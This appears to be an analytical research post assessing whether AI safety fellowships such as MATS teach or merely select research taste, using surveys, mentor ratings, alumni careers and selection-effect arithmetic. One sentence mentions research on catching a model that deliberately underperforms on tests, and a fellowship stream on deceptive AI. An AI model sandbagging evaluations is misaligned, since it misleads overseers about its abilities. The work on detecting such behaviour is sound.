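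A programme could get known outcomes from its own records. MATS has supervised hundreds of projects, and in many of them the team must have chosen between two experiments and later learned which was more useful. With the teams' permission, staff could turn these choices into questions like those of Pan and colleagues. Staff could also ask fellows to predict results. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the results of 1,173 experiments that had already been run, and reran a few to see how much of the prediction error was unavoidable. Both kinds of question would take minutes to answer and mainly test experimental taste.

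To measure strategic taste, the programme would have to pay for expert opinions. The TASTE researchers spent about 90 hours producing 92 usable pairs, or roughly one hour per pair. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts, 370 pairs would cost about $44,000, and somewhat more if no proposal appeared in more than one pair. This is less than 5% of what 80 fellows could spend on computing in twelve weeks at $1,000 each per week.

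The programme should find some of those experts outside its own community. The TASTE researchers came from MATS and Constellation, an AI safety research centre. A fellow who spends three months among similar people might gain a few points just by learning which projects are popular there. That explanation becomes less likely if the fellow's score rises as much with judges from elsewhere.

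## How much does fellows' judgement improve during a fellowship?

Programmes have mostly asked fellows to rate their own judgement, which is much easier than testing it. The most direct published figure comes from MATS, which asked its winter 2023-24 fellows to rate their research taste on a ten-point scale at the start and end of the programme. The average rating rose by 1.35 points.

MATS asked how well fellows could "independently iterate on research direction", for example by updating a proposal, noticing confusion or turning back from an unproductive direction. It described five points on the scale:

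- **1:** needs significant guidance on direction
- **3:** often isn't confident about when to drop a direction and try another
- **5:** can tell when they are stuck, but can't necessarily find a direction that will give good results
- **8:** can typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently
- **10:** could lead a research team

A fellow who started at 5 and improved by the average amount would finish at 6.35, nearly halfway to 8, the level at which fellows can find good directions alone. This is surprisingly fast. At the same rate they would reach 8 after about 22 weeks, whereas LASR Labs warns applicants that this kind of judgement often takes many years to develop. Early improvement may be easier, or part of the rise may not reflect better judgement.

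Fellows also rated three other abilities, and mentors rated all four once, halfway through the programme.

| Ability | What fellows rated | Average change in self-rating | Mentors' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Understanding of the major alignment organisations' agendas | +1.93 | 6.9 |
| Depth | Technical skill in their own research area | +1.53 | 7.4 |
| Research taste | Iterating on research direction independently | +1.35 | 7.2 |
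| Theory of change | Understanding AI risk and making plans that would reduce it | +1.25 | 7.0 |

Fellows thought they had improved most in their knowledge of the field. We would expect this from the feedback argument, since a fellow can find out over lunch what an organisation is working on. But the other three average changes are close together, and only 56 of the 63 fellows completed the final survey. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so fellows may have improved as much in taste as in technical skill.

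### Why the rise is hard to interpret

MATS had no comparison group, and many fellows would have learned something about research anyway. When MATS asked fellows what they would most likely have done that winter without the programme, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% said such research with a mentor. If people like these would have gained 0.8 points in ten weeks on their own, the fellowship added only about half a point.

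Fellows also couldn't see their first answers when they gave their second. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who reported on MATS's summer 2023 cohort, describe a fellow who first said there were 30 people in the field they could ask for advice, then said 20 eight weeks later, after several networking events. The fellow probably hadn't lost ten contacts, but had estimated the number differently the second time. If people are this inconsistent about something they could count, their ratings of their own judgement can easily shift by a point or two. Across a whole cohort, though, these errors should mostly cancel out.

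Averaging across fellows won't correct for changing standards if most fellows' standards move the same way. Suppose a fellow rates their taste at 6 in the first week, then watches their mentor take five minutes to reject an idea they would have spent a month on, and realises they should have rated themselves at 4. If they rate themselves at 6 again at the end, they have improved by two points but the survey records no change. Self-ratings can also overstate improvement. A fellow who has learned to talk about research like their mentor may feel more capable than they are, and someone who has just given up a winter for a programme has some reason to want it to have worked.

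ARENA, a five-week taught course in machine learning for AI safety, asked its 27 participants in autumn 2025 to rate their confidence before and after the course. Their confidence in reinforcement learning, which the course covered for one week, rose from 3.2 to 5.8, and their confidence in evaluating language models rose from 4.2 to 7.0. Some participants said these rises understated what they had learned, because they hadn't realised at the start how much they didn't know. ARENA considers this problem difficult to fix.

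Those rises are about twice as large as the rise in taste at MATS, and they took half the time. Taste may well be much harder to teach than reinforcement learning, but the size of a rise also depends on where participants start. ARENA's participants began at 6.8 for the basics of neural networks and rose by only 1.2.

### A survey that found no rise

In summer 2022, three existential risk research programmes, based at Stanford, in Cambridge and in Switzerland, gave their fellows the same survey. The Cambridge programme later became ERA. All three paired fellows with mentors for eight to ten weeks, much as MATS does, but many fellows worked on pandemics, nuclear war or climate change instead of AI.

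The fellows rated how comfortable they would feel taking on a research project of at least a year in which they had a mentor but needed to generate significant ideas themselves. The average rating hardly changed, as many ratings rose slightly and a few fell sharply. Yet fellows named learning to do research as one of the most valuable parts of the programme. They rated their gain in research skills at 5.7 out of 10, where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic internship of the same length.

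A reader asked how people could learn to do research without becoming more comfortable doing it. One of the organisers suggested that fellows might have improved while also discovering how hard research is, or that they might not have improved and wanted to believe they had. The organiser thought the way to find out was to measure research skill without relying on self-ratings.

In the survey, fellows' comfort with starting an organisation or running a major event rose more than their comfort with research at every programme, although these were research fellowships. Fellows may become a little more confident about everything over a summer, which could also explain some of the rise at MATS. This is weak evidence, because the organisers could match the first and last answers of only 25 people, and comfort isn't the same as taste. But it's a good reason not to treat 1.35 points as the usual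 effect of a mentored summer.

Other programmes tend to publish what fellows produced and where they went next. These results don't separate the fellow's judgement from the mentor's. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, summarised its 2024 fellowship by research outputs and career changes, and quoted a mentor who called one paper "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". It attributed that year's more sophisticated work to more senior fellows, so the improvement partly reflects better selection. SPAR, which matches newcomers with mentors' projects for three months, lists publications, prizes, jobs and lasting collaborations. ERA published a post on what its former fellows were doing, but said it was not meant as proof of impact.

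### What fellows thought they had learned

MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows about taste only at the end of the programme. Fellows rated how much it had improved their ability to iterate on research direction and to develop a theory of change, from 1 (no change) to 10 (significant increase). The averages were 6.9 and 5.9, respectively. This wording partly avoids the problem of shifting standards, because fellows judge their past and present selves by the same standard. But it also encourages them to credit MATS for any improvement, and the scores can't be converted to the scale MATS used the following winter.

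The comments that Rocket and colleagues quote are more informative than the averages. One fellow reported getting better at doubting their own hypotheses and finding the most efficient way to disprove them, which is a good description of experimental taste. Another mostly reported more confidence. This fellow had assumed that researchers had already answered every question a paper raised, or found it dull, but now thought a lot of easy and useful work remained. They might be right, but they would also think this if they had become bolder without gaining better judgement.

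A third fellow credited the cohort, who spent all day telling each other which approaches would fail and what to read. The fellow guessed that this had improved their own research iteration threefold. Some of that improvement may have depended on having the cohort nearby.

A fourth fellow said their mentor had explained a lot of his thinking about research, and that they would have worked on far less promising things without his research taste to guide them. These remarks describe both learning from the mentor's judgement and relying on it, and the fellow may not have been able to say how much they did of each.

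Mentors may also have contributed less to some of the improvement than we'd expect. Among fellows who rated their mentors equally highly, those who gave their mentor less of the credit for the programme's value were more likely to report getting better at theories of change. Rocket and colleagues think this suggests that coaching and other parts of the programme helped. With 60 fellows and several survey questions to compare, the pattern could also be due to chance.

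At the end of the winter programme, MATS asked fellows what obstacles they still faced to a successful career in AI safety, and one answered "Research taste".

### Did mentors inflate their ratings?

Mentors can compare a fellow with other researchers they have worked with, so their ratings should be less affected by shifting standards. But in winter 2023-24 mentors rated fellows only once, midway through the fellowship, so their ratings can't show how much fellows improved. MATS compared these ratings with the average of each fellow's first and last self-ratings and found that mentors tended to rate fellows higher than fellows rated themselves, which means either fellows were too modest or mentors were too generous.

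In the summary of its summer 2023 report, MATS said that mentors had rated how enthusiastic they were about each fellow continuing their research, and that 94% of fellows had received at least 7 out of 10. A reader called Vaniver replied that people generally treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so this sounded more like 6% of fellows failing than 94% succeeding, and asked how many had received at least a 9.

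MATS answered that 28% had received a 9 and 18% a 10. It also pointed out that a 7 was a positive score, because the scale defined 5 as being on the fence about whether the research should continue. Another comment said this didn't settle much, because people tend to inflate scores even when the scale treats 5 as the middle. Companies that ask customers how likely they are to recommend a product often count only 9s and 10s as positive, for much the same reason.

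A MATS mentor then said they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was "super obviously justified". This persuaded the sceptical side a little. A later commenter accepted that 46% of fellows getting a 9 or 10 was a good result, but still thought the summary was trying to oversell it, and recommended reporting the average, 8.1, without interpreting it.

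The argument led MATS to correct a chart in its report that had left out ratings of 10. MATS also added mentors' ratings of fellows' technical skill, breadth and taste, which it had cut to keep the report short. The average rating for taste was 7.1.

That is close to the following winter's 7.2, but MATS changed the scale in between. Someone who could typically find fruitful directions independently was a 7 on the summer 2023 scale and an 8 on the winter one. If the winter mentors used the same descriptions as the fellows, the average fellow was rated just above this level in summer and somewhat below it in winter.

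MATS also changed the question about continuing. In summer, a 5 meant that the mentor was on the fence, while in winter it meant that they moderately preferred the fellow to continue. The average was 8.1 both times. Many mentors probably give a promising fellow a 7 or an 8 without paying much attention to the definitions. Otherwise, the scores would mean that mentors thought the winter fellows had worse taste but were keener for them to continue. If mentors did mostly ignore the definitions, the averages show that they were pleased, but show very little about how good the fellows' taste was.

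Rocket and colleagues warn that mentors have different standards and that some didn't respond. The different standards make it risky to compare two fellows with different mentors, but they would matter much less if each mentor rated the same fellow twice. After interviewing hiring managers, research leads and funders in 2025, MATS recommended standardised mentor evaluations as one way to improve the route into AI safety jobs. Mentors could fill in the same form in week two and week ten, which would at least measure the change by one person's standards. The ratings could still be biased, because mentors would know which form came second and that they were partly grading their own teaching.

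### Grading research plans

Fellows hand in a research plan halfway through, which lets someone other than the mentor judge them. In winter 2023-24, ten MATS alumni graded the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. The median scores for each part were 15 out of 20 for describing a risk from AI, and 32 out of 40 for both the theory of change and the planned activities and outputs.

To score well, a fellow also needed concrete steps with measurable goals. A fellow who scored badly may not have thought much about why the project mattered, but one with an assigned project could score well by repeating the mentor's reasons. MATS also ran a workshop and office hours to help fellows with the plans. One mentor said the research manager had helped their fellow write various reports, because the manager knew better what structure MATS expected.

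A low grade is also hard to interpret. In summer 2023, when the average grade was 74, some fellows neglected the plan because they already had funding or didn't want to join the extension phase. Some mentors also told fellows to put their research first, which may have been good judgement.

The summer fellows lost most of their points on the risk and the theory of change. The median winter fellow did about as well on these as on the practical plan. In the meantime, MATS had held a workshop on theories of change and redesigned the assignment around a grant application, so the teaching may have worked. But different alumni graded different fellows. Each fellow also wrote only one plan, so neither cohort's results show how well anyone could have written one on the first day.

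Some fellows then submitted their plans to a tougher judge, the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety research. It funded 30 of the 42 fellows who applied for money to continue into the extension. The share of fellows who felt confident about submitting a grant proposal had also risen during the programme, from at most 31% to 82%, and many fellows' confidence was now matched by approval from outside MATS. But a mentor had helped to shape each proposal, and nobody knows how many of the same fellows the fund would have funded ten weeks earlier.

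After the extension, MATS asked fellows from this cohort how their output compared with their initial goals. Respondents split about equally between falling short, meeting their goals and exceeding them. Most would probably have fallen short if they had been badly overoptimistic, so this is mildly encouraging about their ability to judge what a project can achieve. But fewer than 20 of the 36 fellows answered either of the follow-up surveys, and people may adjust their memory of a goal after missing it. The research plans would be a better record of their goals, because fellows wrote them before they knew how their projects would turn out.

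## Which alumni go on to lead research of their own?

A fellow's later career can show whether they choose good problems without a mentor only if they were free to choose. Someone with two years in AI safety may have worked only on problems that a manager picked. Programme statistics often group that person with someone who runs a research team, so it helps to separate four outcomes.

| What the former fellow does | Who chooses the problem | Evidence of strategic taste |
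|---|---|---|
| Works for an AI safety organisation | Often a manager or senior colleague | Very little |
| Does independent research on a grant | The researcher, if a funder agrees | Some, but mostly of practice at choosing |
| Leads a project or team | The leader, within the employer's priorities | Good, if several projects turn out well |
| Founds an organisation | The founders, if funders or investors agree | Good, if they chose a research direction and it works |

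Leading a team is probably the best evidence of the four. The employer has usually seen the person's work before letting them set a research direction, and a leader makes several choices that colleagues can compare. But some people get the job because they manage others well. MATS calls these people Amplifiers.

An impressive career doesn't always show whether an alumnus leads research of their own. Johannes Treutlein joined MATS in summer 2022 under Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who now works at Anthropic. According to MATS, Treutlein co-authored a paper that Hubinger led, published a follow-up, started a PhD and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. The follow-up may reflect Treutlein's own judgement about what to do next, or the first paper may have made the next step obvious.

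### What the alumni survey found

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* gives answers from 72 of them (46%). Of those 72, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

MATS didn't report how many respondents led a team, and its largest category groups interns with any team leaders. Respondents described a wide range of work. One was co-founding an AI safety company, one was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project, and one had just finished an introductory fellowship elsewhere.

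The independent researchers are also hard to interpret. One respondent had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quick ones, especially those that connected with other people's work, to avoid publishing a result that everyone forgot. This strategy is sensible whether or not the ideas were good. Another had applied for AI safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. Both had worked without a boss, but only the first seems to have wanted to.

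About 85 alumni didn't answer the survey, so the true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of them did, to 90%, if all of them did. People who have left the field have less reason to answer, so the true share was probably below the 78% found in the survey. But busy research leads may ignore a survey too, so we can't tell which way non-response affects the number of leaders.

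Just over half of respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first interview. When MATS asked how the programme had helped with these applications, 49% said it had increased their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could easily recognise. Only 8% said it hadn't contributed.

Respondents were more cautious about their publications. Since starting MATS, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. Most respondents (78%) said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, though "possibly" is a weak claim. In overlapping answers, 24% said MATS had sped it up by at least a month, and 8% said MATS had made it much better.

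None of these questions was about whether alumni had become better at choosing problems. Some written comments come closer. One person said that the most valuable part of MATS was quickly learning how experienced alignment researchers understood the world, mostly from their mentor, and that they still used what they had learned. Another said they had continued to have productive research discussions with their mentor for almost two years. That is a very good result for both of them, but the former fellow could still draw on the mentor's judgement.

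A few alumni thought MATS might have set them back. One former machine learning engineer believed they might have improved more as an engineer in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Another said the experience had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community, and wondered whether this was useful to know.

MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. In an unsigned analysis of the results, MATS lists what alumni credited for its effect on their careers:

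| What MATS provided | Number of respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

Skill comes first, but a CV, connections and a reference all help someone get a job without making them better at choosing problems. According to the analysis, successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond to the survey, so its results should be treated as an upper bound on what MATS achieves.

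### How many alumni have founded something?

In autumn 2025, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the area. By summer 2026, MATS had 631 alumni and reported that 75% of those who had graduated before 2026 were working in the field. The lower figure includes the 2025 graduates, who have had less time to find a job, so it doesn't necessarily mean that more people are leaving.

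Non-response may affect these newer figures less than it affected the 2024 survey. MATS told a reader who asked about that survey that it was separately looking up where each former fellow had ended up, and that it could usually find this from public information. But the figures don't show how many people lead research.

The 10% figure is closer to what we want to measure, but MATS doesn't always describe it the same way. It usually calls these people co-founders of active start-ups, but a longer announcement for its summer 2026 programme called them co-founders of AI safety organisations "or research teams". Someone who starts a team inside a large company has made some of the same decisions as the founder of a start-up, but didn't have to raise money or persuade the first few people to quit their jobs.

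MATS had supported about 450 researchers by autumn 2025, and not all of them had graduated before that year, so the 10% of pre-2025 graduates who became founders amounts to fewer than 45 people. Alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives, including Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Labs, so most of these initiatives probably have only one or two former fellows among their founders.

Counting only "active" cases also excludes a founder who picked a good direction but ran out of money, and includes one who picked a poor direction but had a generous funder.

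MATS thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows in its summer 2023 cohort were responsible for most of that cohort's impact, and said it would take roughly 3 to 12 months after the programme to judge. If so, a small change in the share of alumni who have jobs is weak evidence of whether MATS produces exceptional research leads. But with only a handful of such people per cohort, it is also hard to tell whether a good year reflects the programme or luck.

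### What mentors expected

Halfway through the winter 2023-24 programme, MATS asked mentors what each fellow could probably achieve within a year if they wanted to. Of the 56 fellows they assessed:

- 43 could write a first-author paper for a top conference
- 23 could get a job offer from the safety team of an AI company
- 9 could found a new AI safety research organisation

Mentors thought that nine fellows, about one in six, could found a research organisation. They weren't predicting that these fellows would do so, or that the organisations would choose good problems. MATS already had mentors' ratings of each fellow's research taste, but a founder also needs to raise money and recruit people.

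MATS later followed up with the 36 fellows who had continued into the extension phase, and 18 replied about five months after it ended. One had co-founded an organisation, Decode Research. If one in six had done so, we would expect three, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. Most hadn't planned to found an organisation. Almost everyone who answered an earlier survey, at the end of the extension, had named an existing safety organisation as their first or second choice.

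A third of the 18 were doing independent research, 22% were working on a PhD and 17% had no job. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and did, although one person had joined such a company in a technical role outside safety. Mentors had thought 41% of the cohort could get an offer from a company's safety team. They may have judged the fellows' abilities correctly but underestimated the competition for jobs.

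Several people were doing independent research while they looked for a permanent position. This is another reason not to assume that everyone in the alumni survey's 29% set out to pursue their own research direction. Some may have taken the first job they were offered a few months later.

At the end of the extension, at least 60% of the 16 fellows who answered that survey were still uncertain about their careers, and their doubts included which research agendas were most promising. They had spent ten weeks in the main programme and about four months in the extension. Experienced researchers also disagree about which agendas are most promising, so these doubts don't show poor taste. But few of these fellows seem to have left ready to commit several years to one agenda.

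### How some alumni came to lead

MATS publishes profiles of former fellows. The table shows five who went on to lead an organisation or team, or to supervise other people's research.

| Former fellow | Time in MATS | Mentor | Later role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Winter 2022-23 | Evan Hubinger | Chief executive of Apollo Research |
| Jesse Hoogland | Winter 2022-23 and an extension | Evan Hubinger | Executive director of Timaeus |
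| Thomas Larsen | Summer 2022 and winter 2022-23 | John Wentworth, then Nate Soares | Founder of the Center for AI Policy |
| Nina Panickssery | Summer 2023 | Evan Hubinger | Research scientist at Anthropic and mentor |
| Joseph Bloom | Winter 2023-24 | Neel Nanda | Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute |

Before MATS, Hobbhahn had done a PhD in machine learning and independent alignment research, and during the fellowship he published several pieces on interpretability. He was leading Apollo Research, an alignment organisation in London, at most about 18 months after the fellowship began, since Apollo already existed when MATS surveyed its alumni in the first half of 2024. If we count from the start of his PhD, it took him several years to get there.

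Hobbhahn says that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't have happened without MATS. Founders need to know and trust each other, and MATS let several of them get acquainted and see each other's research progress before committing to anything. This is a good reason to run a fellowship, but it has little to do with taste, since it would hold even if Hobbhahn would have chosen equally good problems without one.

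Hoogland is a better example of someone finding a new direction during a fellowship. He joined a stream on deceptive AI but became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He then helped organise two conferences, which led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability. Timaeus now works on this agenda and on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. By January 2024, about a year after his own cohort, Hoogland was mentoring at MATS.

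This required strategic taste, because nobody in the stream had assigned him the agenda. He also had the extension phase to develop it. He calls MATS the turning point that set him up to become a technical AI safety researcher. It's too early to know whether he chose well, because that depends on whether developmental interpretability helps make AI safer.

Larsen gives the clearest account of improved judgement. Before MATS, he was teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, because he liked the mathematics. He had no view about which parts of alignment mattered. Afterwards, he felt able to concentrate on the most important parts of the problem and on what confused him most. He estimates that he learned more than three times as fast as he would have alone.

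Larsen's later career is only partial evidence of research taste. He continued his MATS work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety. He now does research at the AI Futures Project. Founding a campaigning organisation requires judgement about what would reduce risk from AI, but not about which experiment or theory to pursue.

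Bloom, who has a double degree in computational biology and statistics, leads research at a major government institute. He reached this post within about two and a half years of his fellowship. His team has studied whether auditors can catch a model that deliberately underperforms on a test. MATS's count of founders wouldn't include him for leading this research.

Panickssery's MATS paper, on steering a language model by changing its internal activity, won an Outstanding Paper Award at a leading conference on language processing. The award shows that the project was good, but not how much of the idea was hers. She has since supervised several groups of fellows at MATS and SPAR, which is better evidence of taste.

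A sixth former fellow, Jessica Rumbelow, co-founded Leap Labs. MATS ran its first programme in late 2021, and Rumbelow was already mentoring there by January 2024, so Rumbelow went from fellow to mentor in at most about two years. Rumbelow asked applicants what a model's outputs reveal about its training data, which suggests a mentor with their own research interest to pass on.

Prior experience helps, but some founders had little. One co-founder of PRISM Eval, which builds automated tests for AI models, had no academic background before MATS. After the programme, he helped test GPT-4 before its release, as a contractor for the evaluation organisation METR. He then co-founded PRISM Eval and has since started another company.

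Three of the five people in the table had Hubinger as a mentor. He may be unusually good at teaching research taste or at spotting it, or he may have mentored a lot of fellows. MATS chose which alumni to profile on its website, so these cases show that people can lead research soon after a fellowship, but not how many do.

Outside MATS, an early example is Baig, who was in the Anthropic Fellows Program when he became first author of the TASTE benchmark, with two Anthropic researchers as co-authors. A first author usually does the most to carry out a project, so this is good evidence that he had a lot of responsibility. It is weaker evidence of strategic taste, because Anthropic's mentors usually propose the projects. We would learn more from what he chooses to work on next.

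Some people also attend more than one programme. One researcher who now works on ways to verify international AI agreements had a mentor at SPAR and then another at MATS. If this person goes on to lead a team, both programmes could reasonably count it as a success.

### Do founders choose good problems?

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd argued that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who start organisations. By his figures, applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 50% a year, but the number of people working in AI safety research was growing by only 25%. New organisations would give more people somewhere to work. Kidd acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he had founded an AI safety organisation.

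One commenter replied that founding an AI safety organisation is very hard and generally a bad idea for people without experience in the field. Founders must constantly make judgements without a mentor to defer to, and they often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. The commenter struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced and competent co-founder. Another person asked whether Apollo had started with such a co-founder. Hobbhahn's PhD and earlier research make Apollo a poor example of beginners succeeding, but whether he counts as highly experienced depends on how much experience we require.

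Another commenter pointed out that an ordinary start-up eventually learns from the market whether people want its product. The founders of an AI safety non-profit mostly get feedback from funders, AI companies and their own social circle. Such a non-profit can therefore survive for years because a few funders already believe in what it is doing, so its survival is weak evidence that its founders chose a good problem.

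A third argued that people should found organisations to work on problems everyone else is neglecting. They worried that the usual advice, to join an incubator and ask lots of people for feedback, would produce a fifth evaluations company or a fourth interpretability lab. We learn more about strategic taste from someone like Hoogland, who helped start a research agenda, than from someone who joined a popular one. The founder of a fifth evaluations company might still be an excellent manager, and the field might need the extra capacity.

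Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas thoroughly, and thought that founders of research organisations should often lead papers too. He didn't think they all needed to publish original research first. One critic wanted founders to show good strategic judgement in public writing before they started, or at least spend a substantial period with a mentor who had done so. Someone else asked how anyone could identify such judgement, since the criteria seemed fuzzy.

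Participants in the discussion argued about whether recent MATS fellows think about strategy at all. One critic said half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd said this was wrong, but agreed that, compared with three years earlier, the average fellow now spent far more time on experiments than on reading about strategy, which he considered an improvement. He also said that MATS mostly places people as Iterators, and that the share of strong Connectors seems to have fallen, though their number has generally risen as cohorts have grown.

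A participant who attended in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 took a middle view, guessing in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* that quality had gone down slightly. The earlier cohort had more people who greatly impressed them, but also more who seemed very incompetent. In 2025 they met some people who had apparently never thought much about existential risk, although most were very concerned about it.

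This is one person's memory of two groups, but it fits another commenter's explanation. The first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, many of whom have now attended. If they were also the most likely to start their own research agendas, later cohorts may produce fewer leaders per hundred fellows even if MATS teaches just as well.

### Fellows who became mentors

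At least five former fellows have gone on to mentor at MATS: Hobbhahn, Hoogland, Panickssery, Rumbelow and Arthur Conmy, whom Nanda mentored. The real number is probably much higher, since MATS has had more than 100 mentors. Hoogland and Rumbelow were two of its 23 mentors in winter 2023-24. Bloom has mentored at LASR Labs.

Becoming a mentor is fairly good evidence of a former fellow's strategic taste, because the people who select mentors have to judge that the fellow's research direction is worth several months of other people's time. But the people selecting often belong to the community that trained the fellow, and may share its mistakes.

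Former fellows who become mentors also get more practice. Someone who works alone on one twelve-week project at a time needs almost a year to see the results of four. A mentor with four fellows on separate projects can see the results of all four in a single programme, and will probably have helped to choose most of the projects.

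## Did the fellowship teach these researchers or find them?

Suppose a fellowship has 60 places and 1,000 applicants. A hundred of the applicants already have good research taste. Half of them, and 5% of the other 900, will be leading research within a few years whether or not they get in. The fellowship admits 40 applicants who have good taste and 20 who don't, and it teaches them nothing.

A few years later, 21 of the 60 fellows (35%) lead research, compared with 74 of the 940 applicants the fellowship turned down (about 8%). The fellows' rate is more than four times as high, but the whole gap is a selection effect, caused by whom the programme admitted rather than what it did. If the programme had admitted applicants at random, fewer than 10% of its fellows would have become research leaders without its help, and it would have needed excellent teaching to reach 35%.

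Comparing the fellows with the best of the rejected applicants only partly solves this. Suppose the next 60 people in the ranking include 20 with good taste. Twelve of the 60 (20%) will lead research, so the useless fellowship still looks effective. The gap disappears only near the cut-off. If the last 20 people to get in and the first 20 to miss out each include about ten with good taste, five or six in each group will go on to lead research.

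Programmes publish figures like the 35% but not figures like the 8%. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, LASR Labs, SPAR and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Those that discussed what would have happened without the programme had only asked their participants.

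### How selective are the programmes?

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications. The rate fell to 15% by winter 2023-24 and to 4.3% by summer 2025. Among those who completed every stage of the summer 2025 application, it was about 7%. Pivotal, another AI safety fellowship, typically accepts around 3%, and *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* gives a range of 1 to 5% for similar programmes.

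These rates don't measure how much better the fellows are than the other applicants. If a programme's advertising attracts another thousand people with no relevant background, its acceptance rate falls but it admits the same fellows. Rates also vary within a programme. In winter 2023-24, MATS mentors accepted from 2.6% to 33% of their applicants, so someone who narrowly missed a place with one mentor might have been stronger than a fellow who worked with another.

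MATS made its admissions process difficult on purpose because it believed that most of its impact would come from identifying and developing talent among the most promising applicants. Mentors' time was scarce, so it would also rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one. This policy should leave some good people among the rejected. MATS described those who narrowly missed out as generally quite talented, so they would make a useful comparison group for the fellows.

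Programmes can select for taste without trying to. Ryan Kidd has said that many MATS mentors care mainly about how well someone can carry out research and think that people can learn taste on the job. But a mentor who looks for applicants with several good papers will tend to pick people who have already learned some taste by writing them.

### Can an admissions test find research taste?

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes the research taste test that its author took for the Empirical track in autumn 2026. The test lasted around an hour and a half and presented a fictional scenario involving AI. The applicant had to come up with hypotheses and decide which follow-ups to prioritise. They thought the test was mainly meant to assess whether they could reason well without becoming overconfident or giving too much weight to irrelevant information.

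This is mostly a test of experimental taste, because the scenario includes the problem. Strategic taste matters more in the applications to individual streams, where applicants often have to propose a research direction. The applicant advised others not to propose a follow-up that a paper already suggests, because that shows no original thought. The same answer would have counted as correct on Trehan and Chopra's benchmark.

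Nanda's stream relies on a longer sample of work, a project that takes about 12 hours. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open (due Aug 29)* lists good taste among the things Nanda looks for, and the ideal application teaches Nanda something new. The project gives an applicant time to choose a problem, get a confusing result and decide what to do about it, so it probably shows more of their taste than a 90-minute test.

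It's too early to know whether the MATS test predicts who will choose good problems later, because the autumn 2026 fellows have barely had time to choose any. In the earlier winter 2023-24 cohort, 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect score on a programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. But mentors could use the scores to decide whom to accept, so this doesn't show that high scorers made better researchers. One mentor rejected an applicant with a perfect score and another with a near-perfect score, then wished that their applicants had more programming experience.

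Researchers find it hard to predict who will do well, even among people they know. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who compared first impressions of 60 junior AI safety researchers with later opinions of them. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by a point or more on a ten-point scale. Of the two people who turned out best, one had first seemed "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

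A programme could try to check its taste test by seeing whether high-scoring fellows do better than low-scoring ones. This check can fail even if the test is good, because of what the psychologists Huber, Cohen and Staub call compensatory selection. Suppose a programme selects applicants by adding a taste score to a references score, each out of 10. One fellow gets in with 9 for taste and 5 for references, and another with 5 and 9. If both scores are equally informative, the two should do about equally well, and the taste test will look worthless. An applicant with 5 for both would probably have done worse than either, but the programme never finds out because it rejected that person.

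The autumn 2026 applicant may be a real example. They scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, which they thought was near the bottom, but had already written three research papers. If they do well, their case will make the coding test look less predictive when MATS looks only at its fellows.

A similar problem affected a student fellowship run by a Yale group that promotes effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. The group reported in *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* that its scores didn't predict how engaged people were later. In two rounds, however, it had interviewed 37 and 40 people for about 15 places. One organiser accepted that the admitted applicants' scores may have been too similar to reveal much. To check properly whether admissions scores are predictive, a programme also has to follow some of the people who scored badly.

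### What would the fellows have done instead?

The case that MATS has a real effect begins with what fellows expected to do without it. At the start of the winter 2023-24 programme, they gave these as their most common alternatives:

| Most likely alternative | Share of fellows | What the fellowship probably added |
|---|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% | Feedback on their judgement |
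| A job at a technology company that doesn't work on alignment | 21% | The opportunity to work on alignment at all |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% | A different mentor, and perhaps more time |
| Classes | 13% | Full-time practice at research |

If MATS teaches taste, the effect should be clearest in the first group, who would have done alignment research anyway and chosen all their own problems. One fellow in this group expected that, without MATS, they would have done similar research "more independently and with less mentorship". The fellowship may have given this person less practice at choosing problems but much better feedback.

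The fellowship could move someone who would have taken a technology job into an alignment career without improving their judgement. An engineer may have already spent five years learning which experiments are worth running, and only need a reason and some money to apply that skill to alignment. If they later lead a research team, MATS deserves a lot of the credit for giving them the opportunity.

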